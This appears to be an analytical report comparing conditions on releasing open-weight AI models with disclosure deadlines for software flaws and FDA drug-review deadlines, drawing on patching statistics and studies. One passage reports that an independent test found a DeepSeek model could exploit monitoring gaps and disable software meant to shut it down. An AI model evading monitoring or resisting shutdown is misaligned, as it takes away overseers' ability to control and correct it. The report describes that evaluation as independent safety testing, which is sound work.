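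A careless developer can also lower the standard for careful ones. If a rival publishes a model that DeepSeek would have placed in L3, that model becomes the new open-weight reference, and DeepSeek can treat anything weaker as L1. The upper reference also moves as closed models improve, so an ability that counts as L3 this year may count as L2 next year, with no change in the harm it could do.

Marginal risk is still the right measure for a single decision. If anyone can already download an equally dangerous model, withholding another one protects almost nobody and deprives people of its benefits. The problem arises when developers make many such decisions without considering the total risk.

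DeepSeek's policy partly addresses this. 程 reports that the company must record a model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one. The policy's red lines also describe harms in absolute terms, so they do not change when a competitor releases a model. However, only L2 and L3 models need a red-line analysis. DeepSeek can release an L1 model based on a comparison with an open model whose developer may never have done such an analysis either.

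A limit on total risk works only if every developer respects it from the start. Once someone releases an open model that exceeds the limit, withholding a similar model doesn't bring the total back down. Developers would therefore have to apply the same absolute limit at about the same time, which is a reason for the common thresholds that Özcan and colleagues want.

### What tests can miss

An evidence condition is only as good as its tests. Özcan and colleagues warn that standard evaluations often miss the damage that ordinary fine-tuning does to a model's safeguards. They fear that people may discover only after a model's release that it has crossed a dangerous threshold.

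Experts can also read the available evidence differently. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biological weapons, one from the US National Academies of Sciences and one from the research organisation RAND. Both concluded that AI systems at the time could not create a biological threat without expert help. But the National Academies focused on specialised design tools, while RAND examined general language models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert level. A developer could have cited the National Academies report to justify releasing a model, or the RAND report to justify withholding it.

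The case for waiting is weaker when tests miss dangers, but the earlier example shows that a test can be worth the delay even if it misses most dangerous models, provided the harm would be large. Setting a fixed date would not improve the tests. The greater problem is that tests may repeatedly miss the same kinds of danger. If no test covers a particular danger, such as a skill that emerges only after heavy retraining, a developer could wait for years and learn nothing more about it.

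Better methods can close some of these gaps. A developer can try to train dangerous skills into its own model before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The monitored stages in Thinking Machines' framework can reveal kinds of misuse that nobody thought to test for. But hosted users cannot do everything that people with the weights can, so a period of hosted access without incidents is reassuring only about the kinds of misuse that hosting allows.

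### Developers as their own judges

In both companies' procedures, the developer chooses the standard and decides whether its model has met it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* describes the problem with a formula in which a private laboratory weighs its profit against only the share of the harm it will bear itself, while society bears all of it. If a release would earn the laboratory 20 units and do 100 units of harm, a tenth of which falls on the laboratory, the laboratory comes out 10 units ahead.

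Self-assessment also produces inconsistent decisions. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its Opus 4 model might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons, and applied stricter protections. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek meanwhile published an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. General benchmarks do not measure the same thing as weapons tests, and Anthropic had not disclosed its thresholds, so outsiders could not tell which company had judged correctly. Özcan and colleagues also note that Meta released its Llama 4 models without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework.

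DeepSeek's committee members come from inside the company, including the product team, and inviting outside experts is optional. ChinaTechNews reports that the policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and does not commit DeepSeek to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin. Liu doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

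Separating evaluators from the release team makes it harder for a product manager to rewrite a bad result. DeepSeek also commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate its V4-Pro model independently, and Concordia AI published the results, including the shutdown-script finding, in November 2026. In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that a Chinese safety group had found stronger safety controls in the latest DeepSeek model than in earlier ones, but that the model could still exploit gaps in monitoring and disable software meant to shut it down. Outside tests can therefore produce unwelcome findings, though under DeepSeek's policy its own committee would still decide how to respond.

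Özcan and colleagues would shift more of the judgement to public bodies. They suggest that developers write a safety case, an approach UK AISI uses. The safety case sets out what the developer claims about a model's safety, the evidence for each claim and the reasoning that connects them. Readers can then challenge a particular step instead of having to accept or reject the developer's overall conclusion.

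### Stalled and loosened conditions

A condition with no deadline lets a developer stall, and one that earns more from hosting its models has a reason to. But a developer that wants its weights widely used has a reason to finish the tests and fix any problems they reveal, since it cannot release otherwise. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent, two Chinese companies that publish open models, have announced measures to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

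Supporters of conditions can reply that a needless delay does limited damage, because users can often work with the hosted model or download a competitor's, and the developer can still release later. This argument is weaker for hospitals and others that cannot send their data to an outside server, and when several leading developers stall at once. Requiring the developer to announce a decision by a set date, even a decision to keep waiting, would make stalling easier to see without forcing a release.

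A developer can also loosen a condition without outsiders noticing, and outsiders may have the least information shortly before a release decision. Buhai predicts from a theoretical model that AI companies will publish fewer performance and safety results just before a major release.

Publishing the thresholds before testing starts would let outsiders see if they were later loosened. The removal of DeepSeek's policy is a small example, because readers who had saved a copy could tell that it was gone and still knew what it said. They could not have checked the safety margin for an L3 model this way, because DeepSeek promised only to record it internally.

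## Do disclosure deadlines make vendors fix flaws sooner?

Organisations that report software flaws give vendors anything from a month to unlimited time before publishing the details. If deadlines work as Google believes, vendors that face one should patch faster. The main evidence is a statistical study of flaws from the early 2000s and Project Zero's records of its own reports.

### Deadlines from 30 days to none

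CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes researchers' reports on to vendors, has one of the shorter deadlines. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists, though it may negotiate another date with the vendor. CERT/CC thinks large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet and that a shorter limit wouldn't help.

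The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) buys flaws from independent researchers and reports them to vendors. Its *Disclosure Policy* gives vendors 120 days. If a vendor has neither a patch nor a reasonable explanation by then, ZDI publishes a limited advisory that includes ways to reduce the danger.

eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* recounts that Microsoft has long pressed researchers to coordinate with the vendor. According to Project Zero, the reasoning behind this model is that publishing a flaw before a fix exists puts users at needless risk, so the vendor should always choose the disclosure date.

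AI companies now also have to choose whether to set disclosure deadlines, because their models find flaws in other people's software. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets deadlines that depend on how severe the flaw is. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets none, and the company usually publishes only once the vendor agrees.

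| Organisation | Time before publication | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Sooner if attackers are using the flaw; later if the fix means changing a standard or a core part of an operating system |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 14-day grace period; 7 days if attackers are using the flaw |
| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days | Rare extensions; as little as 15 business days if ZDI cannot reach the vendor |
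| Microsoft's preferred model | No fixed date | The vendor chooses the date |
| Anthropic | 90 days for flaws reported before 1 January 2027; from then on, 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for others | 14-day extension for a vendor making progress; 7 days if attackers are using the flaw |
| OpenAI | No fixed date | May publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, or if the vendor does not respond or act |

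The shortest disclosure deadlines are new. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* shows that the team was still giving Apple 90 days for flaws it reported on 30 October 2026. *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the team will switch to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

Anthropic and OpenAI both cite advances in AI as a reason for their rules but draw opposite conclusions. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) argues that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so nobody can count on keeping it private for months. Models can also help vendors write the fix. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) predicted that its models would find more, and increasingly complex, bugs, which might take longer to fix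 properly, and left its timelines "open-ended by default". Anthropic, writing 17 months later, says it is seeing more rediscovery but gives no rate. Neither company gives figures for how its rule affects the speed of patching.

### How vendors reacted once a flaw was public

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) tried to measure how publishing a flaw affects how quickly the vendor patches it. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that collected reports of flaws. Some flaws in such records are public from the start, some become public while the vendor is working on a patch, and others stay private until the patch is out.

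The researchers used a hazard model. The hazard rate is the chance per day that an unpatched flaw gets its patch on that day. A common form of the model is

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

where h₀(t) is the baseline rate t days after the vendor learns of the flaw, each x is a characteristic of the case, and each b measures how strongly that characteristic raises or lowers the rate. One x can stand for disclosure, with a value of 0 while the flaw is private and 1 once it is public. Others can stand for the severity of the flaw or the type of vendor, so that the model compares flaws that are alike in these respects.

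A hazard model suits this question better than a simple average of patching times. Some flaws are still unpatched when a study ends, and an average would have to leave them out or use a guessed patch date. A hazard model can include them as flaws that went unpatched at least until the study ended. It can also account for disclosure partway through the wait, so a flaw made public after 30 days counts as private for those 30 days and as public afterwards.

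Arora and colleagues found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, a hazard rate 2.37 times as high. Instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors patched severe flaws faster than minor ones, and open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source vendors. The journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), puts the increase in the hazard rate at nearly two and a half times. The researchers repeated the analysis on a second public dataset and got consistent results.

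Vendors also took longer to fix flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. Arora and colleagues suggest that this was because CERT/CC had better communication with vendors and its analysis helped them. CERT/CC's disclosure deadline may be another reason, in which case vendors were responding to the prospect of publication as well as to publication itself.

An example with an invented starting rate shows how much a hazard ratio of 2.37 matters. Suppose vendors patch 1% of the remaining private flaws each day. The share still unpatched after t days is then 0.99ᵗ, which falls to one half after about 69 days. For public flaws, the rate would be 2.37% a day, and the share would fall to one half after about 29 days, making the median wait 40 days shorter. The 29-day median matches the 29-day saving in the study only by coincidence. By day 90, vendors would have patched about 60% of the private flaws and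 88% of the public ones.

By the same figures, a deadline can't achieve much if vendors ignore it until it passes. Suppose a finder keeps every flaw private for 90 days and then publishes those still unpatched, and the hazard rate rises to 2.37% only after publication. The median wait is still 69 days, because vendors have already patched more than half of the flaws before any become public. The average wait falls from 100 days to about 77, compared with 42 if the finder had published everything on the first day. To come close to the effect of instant disclosure, a 90-day deadline has to make vendors patch faster during the 90 days.

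### The public reanalysis

*Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the software engineering statistics blog Shape of Code, reanalysed data that Arora and colleagues had made available. It began with a survival curve, which plots the share of flaws still unpatched after each number of days. In this graph, publicly disclosed flaws went unpatched for longer than private ones, the opposite of what the original study would suggest.

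That curve does not establish that secrecy leads to faster patches. The blog's own explanation is that people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors fix dangerous flaws first. Vendors would then patch privately reported flaws faster even if secrecy had no effect.

Sorting flaws by whether they ever became public before a patch can also mislead, because the longer a flaw stays unpatched, the more time it has to leak. Suppose a flaw leaks on day 80 and the vendor patches it on day 90. A simple comparison would record this as a public flaw that took 90 days to patch, although the vendor patched it 10 days after it became public. A model that treats the flaw as secret until day 80 and public afterward avoids this mistake.

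Shape of Code therefore fitted a Cox model, a widely used hazard model, to 2,242 records from 2001 to 2003. The model adjusted for severity, year, whether the vendor was small and whether the software was open source. The blog concluded that patches for privately disclosed flaws took 35% longer on average, which would support Arora and colleagues. In a later version of the model, the figure was 63%.

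However, the printed results appear to point the other way. In a Cox model of patching, a positive coefficient means a higher chance of a patch each day, and so a shorter wait. Shape of Code reports a positive average effect for private disclosure, about 0.3, but treats it as a longer wait. The model's coefficients for severity and open source support the usual reading, because they are also positive and Arora and colleagues found that both went with faster patching. Unless the data has the private and public labels swapped, the blog's model suggests that vendors patched privately disclosed flaws faster.

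The direction also changes over time. For a flaw of average severity, the blog's coefficients imply that the hazard rate for private flaws was about 2.8 times that for public ones in 2001, 1.4 times in 2002 and only 0.7 times in 2003. An average over such different years does not describe any of them well. The model also explains little of the variation in patching times. Its R², which would be 1 if the model explained all the variation, was 0.148, and 0.231 in the later version.

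It is also unclear whether the blog used the records behind the 137% figure. Shape of Code attributes its data to the US National Vulnerability Database, but the original study's main data came from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus. The reanalysis doesn't confirm the original finding and is too weak to overturn it, but it gives some reason to doubt that one ratio fits every year and every type of flaw.

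Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, also used survival analysis, with data from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's Computer Emergency Readiness Team and vendors' websites. They found that vendors patched flaws faster when they were under legislative pressure. Vendors also prioritized flaws that let attackers read or alter data over flaws that let them put a system out of service. The study was not designed to test disclosure deadlines, but it supports the broader idea that vendors can often work faster than they do and that outside pressure affects whether they try. However, a law can impose penalties that a researcher with a deadline cannot.

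### Project Zero's record

Project Zero has published several sets of figures on how many vendors meet its 90-day deadline. The sets count different things, so each figure has to be read with its denominator.

In February 2015 Google reported that, of 154 Project Zero flaws that had been fixed, vendors had fixed 85% within 90 days. Among the 73 reported after 1 October 2014, the share was 95%. Google took this as a sign that deadlines were working, but counting only fixed flaws skews the results towards fast patches. A flaw reported in December and still open in February was left out, while any December flaw already fixed had necessarily met the deadline. Adobe's Flash team fixed all 37 of its flaws in time.

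The later figures cover many more cases.

| Flaws counted | Total | Fixed within 90 days | Fixed in the grace period | Missed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 to July 2019 | 1,434 | 1,224 (85.4%) | 174 (12.1%) | 36 (2.5%) |
| Reported in 2019–2021 and since fixed | 346 | 294 (85.0%) | 34 (9.8%) | 18 (5.2%) |
| February 2015 to July 2025 | 1,927 | 1,629 (84.5%) | 238 (12.4%) | 60 (3.1%) |

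In 2019, vendors fixed about 85% of flaws within 90 days, or 97.5% including fixes made during the grace period. AskWoody's *Google Project Zero*, a post on a Windows advice site, quotes the 2019 figures, but its headline wrongly gives 97.5% as the share fixed within 90 days. The figures for 2019–2021 come from Schoen (2022), a member of Project Zero, and those up to 2025 come from Project Zero's FAQ.

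The share of flaws fixed within 90 days has hardly changed in a decade. Subtracting the 2019 totals from the 2025 totals leaves 493 flaws. Vendors fixed 82% of these within 90 days and missed both limits for 5%, twice the earlier share. Vendors seem to have reached high compliance early and stayed there, though Project Zero may have moved to harder targets, which would hide an improvement.

These percentages exclude some flaws. Of the 376 flaws that Project Zero reported under its standard deadline in 2019–2021, vendors declined to fix 14, and 8 were unfixed and past their deadline when Schoen wrote. Adding those 8 to the 18 late fixes would raise the share of missed deadlines from about 5% to 7%.

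Schoen also calculated that fixes took an average of 61 days over the three years. The average fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021. He warned that the samples were small and that a change in what the team chose to examine, rather than in vendors' behaviour, could have caused the fall.

The vendor figures suggest that this warning is important. Linux's average fell from 32 days to 15, Microsoft's from 85 to 76 and Apple's from 71 to 64, while Google's rose from 49 to 53. The average for all other vendors fell much further, from 63 days to 29, but they were not necessarily the same vendors each year. Weighted by their 2019 flaw counts, the four named vendors' combined average fell only from about 68 days to 62. Roughly two-thirds of the overall improvement came from the other vendors.

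Vendors also differed greatly in how long they took to fix flaws. Over the three years, Linux fixes took 25 days on average and Microsoft's took 83. Microsoft needed the grace period for 15 of its 80 flaws, and Oracle missed both the deadline and the grace period for four of its seven. Schoen suspects that Microsoft's monthly update schedule makes the deadline harder to meet.

Web browser code is partly public, so the time taken to write a fix can be measured separately from the time taken to deliver it. On average, the fix appeared in the public code about 9 days after the report, and users then waited another 37 days for a version that contained it. For Apple's WebKit, that wait was 61 days. Deadlines may therefore speed up patches mostly by getting companies to ship updates sooner, and less by making programmers work faster.

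The 2025 totals suggest that vendors work towards the deadline. Vendors still had 298 unpatched flaws on day 90, and they fixed 238 of them during the 14-day grace period that followed. Assuming a constant rate within each period, they fixed about 2% of the remaining flaws each day for the first 90 days and 11% each day during the grace period. Part of this rise would have happened without a deadline, because a fix is closer to completion after three months of work than at the start. A day-by-day count would be much stronger evidence if it showed patches bunching just before day 90 and again before day 104.

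### The quarrel with Microsoft and the grace period

In January 2015, Google published details of a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the patch in its monthly update, though Microsoft had asked Google to wait. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* describes this as a dispute over a "rigid" 90-day policy. Google's Project Zero later called a two-day gap of this kind "awkward timing", without naming the vendor.

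By then, the deadline could no longer speed up this patch, since Microsoft had already chosen the release date. Publishing left users exposed for two days, and its only possible benefit was a reputation for keeping to the rule. That reputation has some value if other vendors would otherwise ask for two more days, then two more weeks.

The next month, Google added the 14-day grace period, but only for vendors that could name a release date before the 90-day deadline.

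The grace period explains most of the later drop in missed deadlines. Project Zero's totals imply that before February 2015 it published about 35 of 204 flaws without a patch, or 17%. Afterwards it published 60 of 1,927 without one, or 3%. Without the grace period, another 238 would have counted as late, raising the share to 15%. Vendors fixed about 83% of flaws within 90 days before the change was made and 85% after it, so the extra two weeks do not seem to have slowed them down.

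### Exceptions for the hardest flaws

The longest of Google's ten deadline extensions was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processor design that several companies had to address together. Google kept them private for 216 days, more than twice the normal 90-day limit. Changing how processors and operating systems work together takes longer than correcting a mistake in one program, and publishing on day 90 would have exposed users of many products.

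Four of the other extensions were for flaws in Exynos modems, which connect phones to mobile networks, and lasted between 136 and 174 days. Another four were for flaws that attackers were already using, for which the normal deadline is seven days. One of those took 23 days and the others about 100. The remaining case lasted 145 days.

These cases are too few to change the overall statistics, but they include some of the most serious flaws the team has handled. Project Zero's rule is therefore very strict for ordinary flaws but allows judgement when publishing could do unusually great harm. Project Zero still intends to apply the same deadlines to hardware as to software, and believes the deadlines have led to more investment in hardware security.

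### When deadlines pass and nothing happens

Anthropic's experience shows what can happen to a deadline when a finder reports far more flaws than vendors can handle. Its public dashboard, introduced in 2026, lists 5,087 flaws reported to 680 open-source projects by 2 November. The projects' maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports, and Anthropic knew of patches for 629, about 12% of all the flaws reported.

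That percentage isn't comparable with Project Zero's. Many of the reports were recent, so their 90 days hadn't run out, and Anthropic sent 3,225 to maintainers without having an outside security firm check them, so they may include false alarms. Still, Project Zero sent vendors 376 reports under its standard deadline in three years, a large share of them to Microsoft, Apple and Google. Anthropic sent over thirteen times as many in about a year, all to open-source projects, some of which have only a few volunteers. A deadline can persuade maintainers to fix one flaw before doing other work, but it doesn't increase the time they have for all of it.

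Anthropic also did not always publish when its deadline passed. About three weeks after the dashboard's launch, the security company VulnCheck counted ten flaws that were still secret after 90 days and another 168 due to reach 90 days within a month. In a November post, Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity flaws had passed the deadline unpublished, and gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days. It announced the move to 30- and 45-day deadlines in the same post.

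Waiting may have been justified, since publishing hundreds of unpatched flaws in widely used software could do a lot of damage. But maintainers who notice that flaws are not published on day 90 have less reason to hurry the next time. A shorter deadline may not make them faster if they doubt that Anthropic will enforce it. The company plans to help maintainers by including a suggested patch where possible and by agreeing on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports.

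### How much of this is due to deadlines

The clearest sign that vendors delay without a deadline comes from organisations that used to set none, such as ZDI, which originally kept every flaw private until the vendor had patched it. Dark Reading reported that ZDI came to think some vendors were too comfortable with this, and in 2010 ZDI introduced a six-month limit. CRN's *HP's Zero Day Initiative Gives Vendors Patching Deadline* put the backlog at the time at around 120 unfixed flaws, some three years old. These were the slowest cases, so they don't show how long a typical patch took, but they show that without a deadline a flaw can stay secret and unpatched for years.

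The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) later shortened its disclosure deadline from 180 days to 120, and says this helped reduce the time vendors took to fix flaws. It also says it could make the change because of data it had collected on patch releases. If that data showed vendors were already patching faster, part of the improvement came before the shorter deadline.

In a similar before-and-after comparison, Project Zero found that one vendor became 40% faster over seven years at responding to flaws in the same product. It also reports that another vendor doubled the frequency of its security updates in response to the policy. Comparing reports about the same product removes some of the differences between flaws. But over seven years, a company could also hire more security staff, automate its testing or change how it ships software for reasons unrelated to the policy. Project Zero does not name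 either vendor.

None of these organisations had a control group. A proper test would take similar flaws in similar products and randomly choose which vendors got a deadline. Instead, Project Zero's researchers choose what to examine, and they report mostly to large companies with security teams. Schoen points out that vendors may also respond unusually well to these reports because they trust Project Zero. Such vendors might respond quickly even without a deadline, and more slowly to an unknown researcher who sets one.

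Some vendors seem to put Project Zero's reports ahead of those without a deadline, so faster patches for the flaws it reports could mean slower patches for others. If a company has a fixed number of engineers, part of the measured improvement may come only from fixing flaws in a different order. Users benefit from that change only if the flaws Project Zero reported were more dangerous than the ones that had to wait.

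The studies also measure different things. Arora and colleagues estimated what happens once a flaw is public, when customers can complain and attackers can read the details. Project Zero threatens to publish on day 90 but usually doesn't have to publish an unpatched flaw, so its record mostly reflects the effect of the threat. Instant disclosure gives the vendor no time to work on a fix before the flaw is public. The 137% increase and the 29 days therefore cannot simply be credited to a 90-day deadline. Such a deadline might have a smaller effect because the pressure is weaker, or a larger one because vendors start work before any details are public.

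Credible deadlines probably prevent the longest delays. ZDI's backlog, Project Zero's experience before it set deadlines, and the rush of patches just after day 90 all suggest this. Their effect on how soon a typical flaw gets fixed is much less certain, because vendors who patch in 25 days would probably have met a 90-day deadline without trying. Patching sooner is also an improvement only if the patches work.

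The changes planned for 2027 could provide better evidence. A serious flaw that Anthropic reports on 31 December 2026 will have a 90-day deadline, and one it reports the next day will have a 30-day deadline. Researchers could compare otherwise similar reports from just before and after that change, and do the same when Project Zero shortens its deadline in February. Vendors' tools and staffing should change little within a few weeks, so a sudden drop in patching times would be hard to explain without the shorter deadline, unless finders had held back easier flaws until it took effect.

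## Does a deadline make the work worse?

A vendor facing a deadline can put more people on the patch or check it less. The patch may arrive on time either way, and it then counts as a success in an on-time rate such as Project Zero's, even if attackers soon find a way around it. Judging deadlines therefore also requires evidence on the quality of rushed work, and that evidence is much scarcer than evidence on speed.

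### Project Zero's full 90 days

Until the end of 2019, Project Zero published the details of a flaw after 90 days or when the vendor fixed it, whichever came first. When a vendor patched quickly, attackers could therefore read about the flaw sooner. According to Willis, the policy's one primary goal in those years was faster patches.

In 2020 the team tried keeping the details private for the full 90 days, even if the patch came out on day 20. Willis explained that vendors had too often been "papering over the cracks", blocking the reported attack without fixing its root cause or looking for variants, which are closely related flaws an attacker could try next. The team worried that its demand for speed might make this worse, so it added thorough patches and wider installation to its goals.

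Under the trial, a vendor that patched on day 20 still had 70 days before publication. In that time, users could install the patch, and the vendor could look for variants and issue a better patch if the first was inadequate. Under the old rule, the vendor might have had to do that work after attackers had read the report.

In 2020, Project Zero also set a rule for incomplete fixes. Previously, the researcher on the case chose whether to report the remaining hole as a new flaw or add it to the old report. Under the new rule, the team told the vendor about the hole and added the details to the existing report, with no new deadline. If that report was already public, the vendor got no private time to repair its mistake. This gives vendors a strong reason to fix a flaw properly the first time, but it also puts users at risk when a patch fails, because attackers can learn of the hole before it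 is closed.

A year later, Willis (2021) reported that the team had seen no significant shift in how long vendors took to develop patches, but did not say whether the patches had become more thorough. Vendors still objected that the details came out before most users had installed the patch. Project Zero therefore moved to its present 90+30 timetable and kept the rule on incomplete fixes.

The trial was poorly suited to measuring patch quality. Every vendor moved to the new rule at the same time, and the limit for producing a patch stayed at 90 days, so no group worked under a looser deadline for comparison. The extra 30 days of secrecy delay attackers, but Willis conceded that they also slow outside defenders who want to test a patch or look for variants. Those defenders include some of the people most likely to notice a bad patch.

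### How often patches fail

Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, estimated how often security fixes go wrong. They collected 4,080 fixes for 3,094 publicly known flaws in open-source software, then searched each project's change history for later changes that mentioned the same flaw or the original fix. They found more than one change for 682 of the flaws. For 242 of these, developers made all the changes within 24 hours, and Li and Paxson treated each set of changes as a single fix.

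They then drew 50 of the other 440 cases at random and examined them by hand. In 26 cases the first fix had left part of the flaw open, and in 17 it had introduced a new error. Four cases had both problems. Since the 440 cases made up 14.2% of all the flaws, Li and Paxson estimated that about 7% of security fixes are incomplete and about 5% introduce new errors. With a sample of only 50, the share of incomplete fixes could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 9%. It could also be higher, because the search missed any repair whose author did not mention the original flaw. The typical incomplete fix took about six months to correct.

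The study does not record which fixes developers wrote under a deadline. Its data would allow a related test, but Li and Paxson do not report one. The public learned of 21% of the flaws before developers had fixed them, which put those developers under obvious pressure. If haste causes faults, the fixes for those flaws should have failed more often than the ones developers wrote in private.

Ordinary bug fixes fail too, though they rarely come with a disclosure deadline. Li and Paxson cite one study that found 9% of fixes in three Java projects were bad, and another that put the share at 15% to 25% for several versions of Linux. Those studies counted failures differently, so the figures do not show that security fixes are safer, but they do show that programmers write many bad fixes without a disclosure deadline. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection* (2025) examines the causes of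 26 incomplete security fixes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and notes that developers made these mistakes even though security fixes there go through a stricter process than other fixes.

Failed patches matter because attackers exploit the flaws they leave open. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch is available. Stone (2022), a member of Project Zero, examined the 18 zero-days that defenders had detected by mid-June 2022 and found that at least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. For the full year the count was 17 of 41, according to Security Affairs' *In 2022, more than 40% of zero-day exploits used in the wild*. The Record's *More than 40% of zero-days in 2022 were variants of previous vulnerabilities* reports that over 20% were variants of flaws that attackers had exploited in 2020 or 2021.

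Some of Stone's examples look like hurried work. Developers patched one flaw in Windows and another in Chrome's underlying code by blocking the route used in the demonstration attack, and attackers reached the same flaws by different routes. The patch for an iPhone flaw checked whether a number was too large but not whether it was too small. A tight deadline for the original fix could not have caused another example, a flaw in Apple's browser engine. Developers fixed it in 2013 but accidentally brought it back in 2016 while reorganising the code, and attackers were using it in 2022.

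These counts also cover exploited flaws rather than all patched flaws, so they don't show how often patches fail. If vendors patched thousands of flaws well and a few dozen badly, attackers would concentrate on the few dozen, and variants could make up half of all zero-days even though hardly any patches had failed. Four of Stone's 18 zero-days were variants of flaws that attackers had exploited in 2021. Project Zero gives vendors only seven days to fix flaws under attack, so critics of short deadlines would expect many of those patches to fail. But attackers also have good reason to return to code they already understand, and Stone does not compare patches written under different deadlines.

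Stone accepts that protecting users quickly can conflict with fixing a flaw comprehensively, and says vendors may need to invest in things such as staffing, incentives, testing and release schedules. The security company Duo, commenting on these findings, suggests that pressure on vendors may shorten testing or produce an incomplete fix. This is plausible, but Duo offers no measurements to support it.

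The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) believes that the problem has grown. Gorenc (2022), in *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches*, described a decline in patch quality over several years, which cost companies money because they had to install corrected patches all over again. ZDI responded by giving vendors less than its usual 120 days to repair a failed patch:

| Flaw left by a failed patch | Time before publication |
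|---|---|
| Most critical flaws that attackers are exploiting or likely to exploit | 30 days |
| Critical and high-severity flaws where the patch gives some protection | 60 days |
| Less severe flaws with no attack expected soon | 90 days |

Hurley (2022), reporting on the change, blamed poor patches on an industry in which everybody was moving too fast. If that is right, a shorter deadline seems an odd remedy. ZDI's approach makes more sense as a warning to get the first patch right, since a vendor that does so never faces the shorter limit. But a vendor that has already misjudged a flaw has less time for its second attempt. Gorenc promised to track failed patches more closely but gave no figure for how common they were, so it is unclear from the announcement whether quality had fallen or whether ZDI's deadlines had contributed.

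### Drug reviews finished just before a deadline

None of this research compares patches written with and without a deadline. A patch is also a repair, while a safety evaluation ends in a judgement about whether to release something. Drug review is a closer comparison. Since a 1992 law, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had to review most new drugs within a set time. The limit is six months for priority drugs and ten months for the rest, which a 1997 law reduced from twelve. Drug companies pay fees that fund extra reviewers, and the agency could lose money if it misses too many deadlines.

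*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. It reported that the drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal and 4.4 times the odds of a black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. FDA officials disputed the data in a letter to the journal that year, and Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn defended their result in a reply.

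Carpenter returned to the question with Chattopadhyay and other colleagues in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), using a longer run of data. They first examined when the FDA had approved 1,034 drugs since 1950. They used a hazard model, like the one Arora and colleagues applied to patches, to estimate the chance of approval in each month of a review.

After the law took effect, a priority drug still under review was eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, after the deadline, the rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. No such peak existed before the law. For other drugs, a peak appeared at twelve months and moved to ten when the deadline did. Other changes at the FDA could hardly explain a peak that followed the deadline so closely, so this is good evidence that deadlines changed when reviewers decided.

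The team then looked at what happened to 337 drugs after approval. Those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. They also had more safety alerts, but the FDA's deadlines had no clear effect on whether companies stopped selling some forms of a drug.

The figure for withdrawals is very imprecise because the FDA and drug companies seldom withdraw a drug for safety reasons. Its standard error implies a 95% range from about 1.5 to 32. If, hypothetically, 2% of other drugs were withdrawn, the share for drugs approved near a deadline could be anywhere from 3% to 40%. The evidence that there was some increase is much stronger than the evidence that it was sevenfold.

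Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the damage happens in the last weeks of a review, when the FDA often consults outside experts and settles the wording of the label, which tells doctors about doses and dangers. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained that deadlines left too little time for consultation and made them rush to finish labels. The researchers also found that the FDA consulted its advisory committees on fewer drugs once it had deadlines. They did not test directly whether this made drugs less safe.

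Drugs approved just before the deadline might have more problems even if nobody rushed, because reviewers can approve a straightforward drug early, while one that raises awkward questions is more likely to take until the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues controlled for the disease each drug treats, the drug's novelty and priority status, and the company's experience, and checked their results by matching similar drugs. They could not control for reviewers' doubts that did not appear in the data.

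According to HealthDay, Downing and colleagues (2017) followed drugs and other treatments approved from 2001 to 2010 for a median of 11.7 years. They found that treatments the FDA approved close to a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events, but those it reviewed in under 200 days had a lower rate than the rest. So short reviews were not dangerous in themselves. This pattern fits both explanations, since reviewers may have finished early because the drugs were simple, or the work may suffer only when it has to be cut short.

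FDA staff have continued to doubt the link. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, Schick and colleagues (2017) examined more than 200 drugs and found that closeness to the deadline did not help predict withdrawals or black-box warnings. Only 11 of the drugs were withdrawn and only 30 received warnings, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) cites this study and the FDA's 2008 letter as challenges to the original finding.

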